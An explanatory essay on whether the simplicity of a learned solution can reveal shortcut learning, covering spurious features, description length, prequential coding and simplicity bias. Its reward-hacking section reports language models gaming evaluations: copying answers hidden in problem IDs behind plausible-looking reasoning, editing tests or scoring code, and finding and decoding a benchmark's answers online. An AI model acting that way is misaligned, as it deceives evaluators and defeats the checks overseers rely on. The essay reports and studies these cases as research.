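# Can a Suspiciously Simple Solution Reveal That a Model Took a Shortcut?

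## What is a shortcut, and why might simplicity give it away?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. Its designers collect inputs paired with the right answers, called labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until the outputs match the labels. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up following. The designers score the model, usually by its share of right answers on examples kept out of training, and they tend to take a high score as a sign that it has learned the task.

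A *shortcut* is a decision rule that scores well on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change, because it is not the rule the designers intended. The *intended solution* is the rule they had in mind, which keeps working when incidental features of the input change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped a scattered set of failures under this term. For instance, a network that labels cows correctly in a pasture may miss a cow on a beach because it learned to rely on the grass.

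Detecting grass seems much simpler than recognising a cow. Many known shortcuts are likewise simpler than the intended solution, so researchers have asked whether a suspiciously simple solution could warn of a shortcut before anyone knows what the shortcut is.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset in which the task is to say whether an image shows a star or a moon. A person would go by shape, but in the training images stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The researchers trained a three-layer, fully connected neural network on these images. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the label. The network had learned to use location, and had apparently learned nothing useful about shape.

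The fixed layout is an *artifact*, an accidental regularity in the data that a shortcut can rely on. Artifacts can also occur in a simulated environment or in the program that grades a model's work. Shape is a *core feature*, a property of the input that the task is about. Location is a *spurious feature*, one that only happens to go with the label. Size is another spurious feature in these images. The moons are smaller than the stars, so a rule that counted white pixels would also work.

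The first test missed the problem because it was an *in-distribution test*, which means that its images came from the same source as the training images. The usual way to make such a test is to hold back a random part of one dataset. The shape rule gets every held-back image right, and so does the location rule, because every star sits in one of the two star corners. A larger test of this kind would give the same result. The two rules disagree only about images such as a star in the top left, and the test has none.

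An *out-of-distribution test* uses data in which the incidental patterns of the training data are absent or reversed. If each object appears in a random corner, the location rule is right half the time, no better than guessing, while the shape rule is still always right. If the objects swap corners, the location rule is always wrong.

Real artifacts are rarely this perfect. If 5% of the training images broke the pattern, the location rule would score 95% on an in-distribution test and the shape rule 100%. But a designer who sees 95% cannot tell from that number alone whether the network relies on corners or recognises shapes slightly imperfectly.

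The same worry applies beyond toy models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. The models in each set differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights. They scored about equally on held-out data, but their results diverged on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. An arbitrary choice can therefore affect which rule a network learns without noticeably changing its test score.

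Out-of-distribution tests are the obvious remedy, but designing one requires a guess about what might be wrong. The pixel-counting rule fails a test that randomises the size of the stars and moons, but the location rule still gets a perfect score. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* that an ordinary test set is enough to estimate overfitting (learning quirks of the particular training examples), whereas assessing shortcuts depends on all possible unseen data. Looking at simplicity is appealing because a measurement of the learned solution might raise suspicion without anyone first having to guess what the shortcut is.

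### What makes a feature spurious

The distinction between core and spurious features is less clear than the toy example suggests. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on software that picks an algorithm for a given problem, divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but during deployment it adds none. Formally, given the core part, the label depends on the spurious part in training but is independent of it in deployment.

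Taken strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons, because shape already determines the label there and location adds no information. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure from one where the artifact does add information. Their example of the latter is the surgical ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they consider cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule for the training data has to use the ink. With the stars and moons, the core feature, shape, would have been enough, and the data do not determine which feature to use. The looser sense of "spurious" covers both cases and is more useful here.

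Location is a shortcut here only because the designers wanted the network to classify by shape. If they had wanted a corner detector, the same network would be a success and shape would be the distraction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers use the word "spurious" and found that few relied on the statistical definition, a correlation that is not causal. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a human, or could do harm.

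One of their cases is a model that was supposed to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token revealed the hospital, and the hospital's pneumonia rate allowed a decent guess at the diagnosis. The model performed surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. All four objections apply here. In other cases some might apply and others not, and a measure of simplicity cannot settle such a conflict, because it describes the model and not what people wanted from it.

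### From classifiers to reward hacking

Many current models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model produces an attempt, a grader assigns it a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward or the grader instead of doing the task.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of a shortcut. They rewarded a language model for correct final answers to maths problems, but placed the correct answer before each problem, disguised as a problem ID. The model learned to copy the ID, though its written reasoning could still look like genuine problem-solving. When the researchers put a wrong number in the ID, the model failed.

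The ID is the artifact, copying it is the shortcut, and the wrong ID corresponds to the star in the top left corner. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) even counts the pneumonia model as a reward hacker, because the problem can arise wherever one measure stands in for another. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in 2025 that a solution undermines an evaluation when it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

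### The argument from simplicity

The case for treating simplicity as a warning has three premises:

1. The intended task is hard, so a rule that really performs it has to be fairly complex.
2. The artifact is easy to use, so a rule that exploits it can be simple.
3. It is possible to measure the complexity of the solution a model has learned.

Therefore, a solution much simpler than the task seems to need is probably a shortcut.

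In the stars and moons example, the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule. The location rule only has to check whether the object is in the upper or lower half and whether it is on the left or the right. The shape rule has to recognize a star at any position and size. Researchers already use a rough form of this reasoning when they audit datasets. If a crude baseline that ought to fail succeeds, the benchmark is suspect. Geirhos and colleagues recommend trying such baselines, and mention a model that answered questions about a film without access to the film. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news collection, tried predictors that used only the metadata.

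Still, every premise can fail, and the resulting mistakes differ.

People may overestimate how hard a task is and then mistake a good, simple solution for a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues open their paper with a simple explanation that was not a shortcut, Newton's law of gravitation, which accounted for the tides, the planet's orbit and falling objects. Difficulty also depends on the kind of model. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not take the location shortcut because it is designed to apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A solution that is easy for one network may be impossible for another, and human intuition about difficulty is unreliable for both.

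If the artifact takes real work to exploit, the shortcut looks as complex as an honest solution, and a check for simplicity misses it. Dagaev and colleagues' claim that "all shortcuts are simple" was reasonable for image classifiers in 2021, but it is harder to defend for recent AI agents, which can run code and search the web. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that modified the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores, and Rogero reports that exploits in 2026 involved a growing number of steps. In one case that few people would call simple, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them.

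Strictly speaking, the argument requires only that the exploit be simpler than the honest route, and this weaker claim may hold more often. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, saw two models try to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on the harder versions of tasks. That fits the idea that models are more likely to use exploits as the honest route gets harder. But even the weaker claim can fail. In the skin-lesion example, a rule that uses both the lesion and the ink may well be more complex than a rule that uses the lesion alone.

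The premise about measurement is probably the most awkward one. A natural measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, but no general procedure can compute it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, instead estimated how far a record of a network's answers would compress. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs, which allows 128 combinations, so they could write out a network's answers to all of them as a string of 128 zeros and ones. Listing every answer is infeasible for images, because even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions. Researchers have to use proxies, and a poor proxy can make a solution look simpler or more complex than it is. For example, the length of a model's written reasoning is a bad guide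 to how much reasoning it needed because, as Wang and colleagues note, a model can surround a copied answer with pages of plausible working.

To judge whether a solution is simpler "than the task seems to need", we also have to know how complex the intended solution is. For most interesting tasks, nobody can write that solution down, and there would be little need to train a model if they could. In practice, we have to compare the model's solution with another model, an earlier stage of the same model, or somebody's judgement.

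There is also an old intuition that simplicity counts in a theory's favour. Occam's razor favours the simpler of two theories that fit the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry, most philosophers accept this principle, other things being equal, but disagree about why. Elliott Sober adds, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026), that simpler theories often predict new data better. Mingard and colleagues attribute much of the success of neural networks to a built-in preference for simple functions, so the trait that looks suspicious here may be what makes the networks work.

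Whether simplicity is a warning or a recommendation may depend on what exactly is simple. Researchers have measured it in several ways:

- Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a model, or a model together with the labels it must reproduce.
- Sparsity is the share of a network's weights or units that are zero, or that researchers can remove without loss of performance.
- Circuit size is the number of units and connections in the part of a network that suffices for a given behaviour.
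- Prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the network's implied answer for an input no longer changes.
- Reasoning effort, in the version of Wang and colleagues, is how far into its written reasoning a model must get before it can give an answer that earns the reward.

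## How is the simplicity of a learned solution measured?

Most measures of simplicity go back to the idea that a thing is simple if a short description is enough to reproduce it. A sequence of a million alternating zeros and ones is simple because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly isn't, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it.

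### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. With a trained model, the object is often the list of labels, and the program may read the inputs. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) defines the complexity of a dataset as the length of the shortest program that turns each input into its label. For the stars and moons, a program that checks corners and a program that recognises shapes would both work. The complexity of the labels is at most the length of the shorter program, which is probably the shortcut.

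Running every program in order of length may not reveal the shortest one that produces the right output. Some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them all, so it may never be clear whether a shorter program that is still running would eventually produce that output.

No cleverer method can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string either. If a 10,000-bit program could do it, someone could write a slightly longer program, perhaps 11,000 bits, that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That 11,000-bit program would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

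Upper limits are easy to find, though. If a file compressor shrinks a string to 500 bits, the string's complexity is at most 500 bits plus the length of the decompressor. Practical description lengths are also upper limits, because researchers find one description and cannot rule out a shorter one. A short description therefore shows that something is simple, but a long one may only mean that the researchers used a poor code.

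The result also depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for recognising stars would make the shape rule very short. The invariance theorem, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits to a 1965 paper by Andrey Kolmogorov, limits this effect. A general-purpose language can run programs written in any other language through an interpreter, so changing languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. That length depends on the two languages and not on the object being described, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

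A fixed constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can change which of two competing rules is shorter. Suppose the location rule takes 200 bits in one language and the shape rule takes 2,000. If an interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the theorem allows the shape rule to be shorter in another language.

### Describing the model and its mistakes

A trained network rarely predicts every label with certainty, so a description of the labels has to cover its errors and doubts as well. In a *two-part code*, a sender first transmits the model, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the labels. The receiver already has the inputs. The total length in bits is:

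L(model) + Σ −log2 p(y | x)

Here L(model) is the number of bits for the model, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for the input x. The sum runs over all the labels. A correct label takes 1 bit if its probability is 1/2, about 0.04 bits if it is 0.97, and about 10 bits if it is 1 in 1,000, so confident mistakes add many bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that this sum is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are usually trained to minimise.

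The minimum description length (MDL) principle favours the model with the smallest total of two parts: the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the labels given the model. It favours a longer model only if the bits saved on the labels exceed the bits added to the model. A complex model is easier to justify with more data, because the label part grows with the dataset and the model part doesn't. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off to predict when a network will stop using a shortcut.

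L(model) is hard to measure. Blier and Ollivier compared several ways of describing the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Without a model, each label takes log2 10 bits, for a total of 199 kilobits. A two-part code that stores every weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes more than 8,600 kilobits, so describing the model takes far more bits than it saves. Even with published techniques for compressing networks, the code takes more than 400 kilobits.

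A *variational code* gives a much shorter description, at 22.2 kilobits. It replaces each exact weight with a probability distribution, so a weight whose precise value matters little takes few bits. Prequential coding gave the shortest description, at 4.1 kilobits. Not all of these figures come from the same network, but they all describe the same labels, and the longest description is about 2,000 times as long as the shortest.

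Most of the bits in the 32-bit figure record precision in the weights that makes no difference to the answers, so the figure doesn't show that recognising digits takes a very complex rule. The sender could round the weights, but Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts.

### Prequential coding

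*Prequential coding*, short for "predictive sequential" coding, avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, the network's architecture, its starting weights and the exact training procedure, including the random seed. Only the sender has the labels. They proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a model. If there are two possible labels, each one costs 1 bit.
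2. Both sides train the network on all the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure from the same starting point, so they get identical networks.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the network's predictions. Labels that the network already predicts well cost little.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.
5. Both sides train a final network on the full dataset.

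The receiver now has both the labels and the final network, although the sender never transmitted a weight, so the total number of bits sent must account for both. To separate the two, Marty and colleagues first calculate how many bits the labels would have needed if the final network had been available from the start. This is the *final loss*. Subtracting it from the total gives the *excess loss*, the extra bits used while the network was still learning, which serves as an estimate of the model's description length. By this measure, a model is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

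In an invented example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels arrive in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. One network learns a shortcut and another learns a slower rule.

| | Labels | Shortcut, bits per label | Shortcut, total bits | Slower rule, bits per label | Slower rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Block 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Block 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5 | 100 |
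| Block 4 | 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.15 | 90 |
| **Whole code** | 1,000 | | 220 | | 370 |
| **Final loss** | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.05 | 50 |
| **Excess loss (the model)** | | | 170 | | 320 |

After training on all 1,000 labels, both networks have a loss of 0.05 bits per label, or 50 bits in total. The shortcut therefore accounts for 220 − 50 = 170 bits, and the slower rule accounts for 370 − 50 = 320. The final loss can't distinguish the two networks, which differ in how many labels they needed to reach it.

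The figures also depend on where the blocks begin and end. If the sender had transmitted the first 200 labels as one block at 1 bit each, the total would be 220 bits for the shortcut and 340 for the slower rule. The gap would shrink from 150 bits to 120, although neither rule had changed. Smaller blocks give a tighter estimate, but each additional block requires another round of training.

Measuring two rules separately takes some work, because a network trained on ordinary data could learn either one. Marty and colleagues shuffled every feature except one, so that only that feature could predict the label, and trained networks on the result. This is a good way to compare known candidate rules, but someone has to identify them first, which a warning based on simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary. The method is also slow enough that the researchers kept to small networks and images of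 32 by 32 pixels.

### Does the excess loss really describe the model?

A prequential code encodes only labels, not weights, but Blier and Ollivier argued informally that it must still contain a description of the model. Yang and colleagues later proved that, on average, the code's length exceeds the final network's training loss by at least the description length of the trained weights.

The theorem uses a description length that is shorter for weights the training procedure would produce more often if the labels varied. The proof also assumes that the network fits its training labels closely, but doesn't memorise them so thoroughly that the labels can be inferred from the weights. Yang and colleagues could not check this condition directly.

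*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the final loss on new test data, whereas Yang and colleagues use the training data. The choice matters most when a network memorises. If 1,000 yes-or-no labels are random, nothing can predict the next block, so the whole code takes about 1,000 bits at best. If the final network has memorised every label, its training loss is zero, and subtracting that loss leaves a "model" of 1,000 bits. The network still needs at least 1 bit for each new random label, so subtracting the test loss instead leaves about zero. Donoway and colleagues' measure therefore counts only what helps with new data.

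For a typical shortcut, the two calculations should roughly agree, because a shortcut does help with new data from the same source. A low excess loss therefore doesn't show that a model avoided shortcuts. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the excess loss and the gap between training loss and held-out loss. But the held-out photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, and the location rule for stars and moons would also have had a small gap in that kind of comparison.

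### Probing a network and probing a dataset

Researchers have also used description length to study what information a network's internal activity contains. A common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activity in one layer of a network. High accuracy suggests that the layer contains information about that property, but a probe may also do well by memorising.

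Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given a layer's activity. They tested this on ELMo, an early pretrained language model, using real part-of-speech labels and a control task that gave each distinct word a random tag. A probe could succeed on the control task only by memorising each word's tag.

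On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was misleading. The probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and only 93.7% on the real ones. But its prequential code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the random tags. A variational code gave a similar result, with 267 kilobits against 163. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

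This suggests that complexity may distinguish two solutions when accuracy doesn't. But the worse solution here was the more complex one, and the control task had no regularity to find, whereas a shortcut relies on a real regularity, though the wrong one. A short code for a spurious feature shows that a probe can easily read the feature from the network's activity, but not that the network uses it.

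Perez and colleagues applied the same idea to datasets. Their method, Rissanen Data Analysis, is named after Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the MDL principle. It tests whether a capability is useful for a task by giving a model access to it and checking whether this shortens the description of the labels. A capability can be anything that adds to or changes the input. For example, a model that has to answer "Are there more cubes than spheres?" about a picture might also receive the number of each. As expected, supplying this information shortened the description.

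Perez and colleagues then studied HotpotQA, a set of questions that are supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They found that pointing the model to paragraphs with the answers to parts of each question shortened the description, mostly in the earlier stages of learning. Some earlier studies had found little benefit from splitting the questions into parts, but they had compared models only after full training. With enough data, the model could learn the necessary skills by itself, so those comparisons missed most of the effect.

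Researchers can also use the method to look for artifacts. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled as positive or negative, Perez and colleagues hid masculine words in one version and feminine words in another. The labels took more bits to describe when masculine words were hidden than when feminine words were, even though feminine words were more common in the data. Gender should have little to do with whether a sentence is positive, so this may well be an artifact. But the researchers had to suspect gendered words before they could test them, and the result doesn't show that any particular model relies on them.

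### Counting the parts of a network

Besides bits, researchers can measure simplicity by sparsity, the share of a network that is zero or removable. Some studies count weights and others count whole neurons. Heavy pruning always changes a real network's behavior at least slightly, so researchers also have to decide how much loss to tolerate.

The variational code in Voita and Titov's experiment removed unneeded neurons during training, so neuron count can be compared with description length as a measure of simplicity. The probe began with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. On ELMo's lowest layer, 33 and 49 neurons remained for the real parts of speech, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags. The real task was simpler by both measures.

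Sparsity and information content can rank networks differently. If two networks start at the same size, one left with 1,000 weights of 20 bits each is sparser than one left with 5,000 weights of 2 bits each, but its weight values contain more information. Recording which weights survived also takes bits. Picking out 1,000 weights from a million takes about 11 bits per surviving weight, in addition to the bits for their values. And because sparsity is a proportion, a sparser network can still have more weights. A network that keeps 10% of 10 million weights is sparser than one that keeps half of a million, but it has twice as many weights left.

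Circuit size, by contrast, counts only the parts of a network that suffice for one behaviour. Some studies count neurons, some count larger components, and others count only the connections between parts. A large language model with few removable weights could still use a tiny circuit to copy an answer from a problem ID, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Measuring the model's overall sparsity would probably not reveal this shortcut.

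### How precisely the weights have to be set

A network can also be called simple if its weights can change a lot without making it perform much worse. *Singular learning theory* is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Its *local learning coefficient*, written λ, measures how much room there is for such changes around the weights of one trained network.

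The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by no more than a small amount ε shrinks as ε gets smaller. The volume is roughly proportional to ε to the power of λ, so a small λ means that it shrinks slowly and that the weights need less precision.

In a model with two weights, if both matter and the loss rises like a bowl around the best setting, the region is an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, the region is a long strip with a width proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. The number of bits needed to specify a setting inside the region grows as λ times log2(1/ε). For an ε of 1/1,024, that is about 10 bits in the first case and 5 in the second, even though both models have two weights.

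In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, there is a two-part code whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data, grows mainly as this coefficient, λ, times the logarithm of the number of examples. They then compared estimates of λ with how compressible the open Pythia language models were in practice, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights and copies saved at different points in training.

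The researchers rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and looked for the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Models with a larger estimated λ generally needed more values. The relationship was close to a straight line over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit), although the researchers left some saved copies of the models out of the fits. They caution that the estimates of λ are sensitive to technical settings and probably differ from the true values.

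The agreement suggests that both methods measure something real about complexity, but the experiment did not involve shortcuts. It also measured the complexity of each language model as a whole, which a shortcut on one narrow task might barely change.

### When the measures disagree

Some functions are simple when measured by Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can compute them, but complex when measured by circuit size. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A program can predict whether the middle cell will be alive after 1,000 steps in a few lines, because it can state the rule once and repeat it in a loop. An ordinary feedforward network has no loop, so a direct implementation needs 1,000 copies of the rule, one after another, which makes the circuit very large.

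Finzi and colleagues point out that a learner with limited computing power might not use the rule, and could instead learn to recognise the moving shapes that emerge in the game and predict how they interact. This may involve more structure than the rule that generated them. They give another example in AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of a game and a training algorithm. Both are short to describe, but the resulting networks are large. A program that reruns the training would be a short description of those networks, but it would be of little use for judging how complicated their play is.

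Pretraining causes a different kind of disagreement. A network that has already seen many images may have useful detectors for shapes, so it needs fewer labels to learn a rule based on shape. Marty and colleagues argue that pretraining reduces the number of bits a complex solution requires, because the network has already learned some of the necessary structure. In the worked example, the same slower rule might drop from 320 bits to 150, which is fewer than the shortcut required for the untrained network.

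Consistent with this, the extra answers in HotpotQA shortened the description less for a pretrained model than for the same architecture trained from scratch, perhaps because pretraining had already supplied some of the same help. Donoway and colleagues study this effect to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The model may fail the task before fine-tuning in both cases, but teaching a missing ability requires more information from the training data.

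A description length therefore always depends on the learner and its starting point, so Perez and colleagues compare only figures from the same learning algorithm. The same caution applies to the other measures. Two sparsity figures are comparable only if the researchers used the same pruning method and tolerated the same loss. Prediction depth depends on how many layers a network has, and reasoning effort depends on how a model writes out its work.

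In the worked example, 170 bits is small only compared with the 320 bits of the slower rule, measured with the same kind of network, the same starting weights and the same blocks. There is no general threshold in bits below which a solution becomes suspicious.

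## Why do neural networks settle on simple shortcuts?

When several rules fit the training data, a trained network usually ends up with one of the simpler ones, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Without this bias, measuring simplicity would do little to reveal shortcuts. Researchers have mostly studied it with datasets built so that two or more features predict the label. They know in advance which feature is simpler, and they can test after training which one the network uses.

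### A simple feature against a better one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity precisely by using features that are single numbers and counting the cuts needed to separate the classes. The fewer cuts a feature needs, the simpler it is. A *linear* feature is above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones, so it needs one cut. With a *slab* feature, the classes alternate in bands along the number line, so five bands need four cuts and seven bands need six.

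In one dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 slab features with five bands each, and every feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled all 49 slabs at once, none of the networks' answers changed, and their confidence hardly changed. The networks could have learned the slabs, because networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy.

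A network that uses only one of fifty perfect features loses no accuracy on ordinary test data. In a second dataset, the simple linear feature was made less reliable than the others by removing its information from 10% of the examples. A rule based on it could get only about 95% right, while a rule based on any one slab, now with seven bands, could still get 100%. Six networks of different sizes scored 94% or 95% on test data, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. An extensive search over training settings did not help. The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that could not be classified from the linear feature, but they still had not learned the slabs.

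Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the photographs apart. Two common ways to make models more robust, combining several networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not get the networks to use the complex features.

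These datasets are extreme by design, and natural features rarely separate so cleanly. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers rely on partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a "feature". They rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### Equally predictive cues

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used more familiar features: the colour, size, shape and orientation of small figures on a black background. In the training images, all four changed together, so any one was enough for a perfect score. The test images combined them differently, so when a figure had the colour of one class and the shape of another, the network's answer showed which cue it had learned.

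Colour was the dominant cue in three quite different architectures, each trained from ten random starts. A fully connected network and a vision transformer classified by colour almost every time and scored about 33% on the other cues, which is chance for three classes. A convolutional network also relied mostly on colour but learned something about the other cues. When colour no longer predicted the label, size became the dominant cue.

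The researchers then estimated each cue's complexity by searching for the smallest version of the convolutional network that could fit its labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 weights were not enough. This ranking closely matched the order in which the networks relied on the cues. The number of weights is a crude proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, and there were only four cues, but the differences are large.

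The results for photographs of faces were less clear. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these fully explained their perfect scores on images like those in training. Scimeca and colleagues suspect the networks also used another shortcut that nobody had labelled.

Reliability and simplicity may not fully explain which feature a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant before mixing both into the input. Because the two were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent, so the researchers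 counted only the reliance beyond that level.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature, such as when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in networks without nonlinear units.

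Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for this trade-off in very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. More predictive features have class averages farther from zero. A network with *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, is more sensitive to the feature for which this distance multiplied by the amplification is larger. In a linear network, amplification has no such effect.

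In images, a feature's size can have the same effect as amplification. A standard network relied too much on a circle because it covered more pixels than a square, even though the square predicted the label better. In pictures of birds against land or water, shrinking the background or removing its colour helped a network recognise birds in unusual surroundings.

Multiplying a feature's value by 64 does not shorten the rule that uses it. The networks tended to use whatever was easy for them to extract, which overlaps only partly with what has a short description. Prequential coding may reflect ease of extraction better, since a network can probably learn an amplified feature from fewer examples.

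### Predicting which feature a language model will use

In all these experiments, the researchers trained a network and then looked at what it had learned. In 2021, Lovering, Jha and colleagues asked whether they could predict what a pretrained language model would learn from fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuned models were more likely to rely on features that were easy to extract after pretraining, even if those features were less predictive.

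In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether this also holds for reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2, a small early language model, for continuing film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature, and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a high rating out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

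For each feature, the researchers measured how many bits it took a probe to learn to detect it, following the method of Voita and Titov. They then calculated a ratio:

MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

A ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract. In the rating task, the ratio was 117/207, or about 0.57. The lowest ratio was 0.19, for a task in which the target feature was an even number of spaces near the start of the prompt and the spurious feature was a dash. Swapping the roles of the two features gave the highest ratio, 5.64.

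When the two features always occurred together in training, the ratio was a good guide to the result. The higher it was, the more reward the model earned on test prompts that contained only one of the features. Counterexamples, prompts with the spurious feature alone, made the model less likely to rely on it, but more of them were necessary when the target was harder to extract:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Share of counterexamples needed |
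|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | A dash | 0.19 | 50% |

The figure for counting spaces is misleading because the model had apparently learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. That earns a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, but the model's reward collapsed on prompts with both features.

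The main experiment had only six tasks, each with one artificial pair of features, and the researchers excluded runs where training did not produce a good policy. Still, their measurements of the features, made separately from the fine-tuning, indicated which of two known features the model would use.

### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

Marty and colleagues go further and predict the amount of data at which a network will switch from one feature to another. In their theory, a network behaves as if it followed the MDL principle. Some of the bits for the labels reflect randomness that no rule can predict, and these are the same for every rule. The comparison therefore comes down to:

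bits for the model + N × excess bits per label

N is the number of training labels, and the excess is how many more bits each label takes than it would under the best possible prediction. A simple but imperfect rule can therefore have the lower total when N is small and lose that advantage as N grows.

Suppose that a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.05 bits per label, while a robust rule takes 2,000 bits and has no excess. These figures are invented, but they show how the totals change:

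| Training labels (N) | Shortcut, total bits | Robust rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 2,000 |
| 36,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,200 | 2,000 |

The totals are equal when 200 + 0.05N = 2,000, which gives N = 36,000. If the labels are yes or no and the shortcut's confidence matches its accuracy, an excess of 0.05 bits means it is wrong about once in 180 examples. If it were wrong once in 20, the excess would be about 0.29 bits, and the switch would come at about 6,300 labels.

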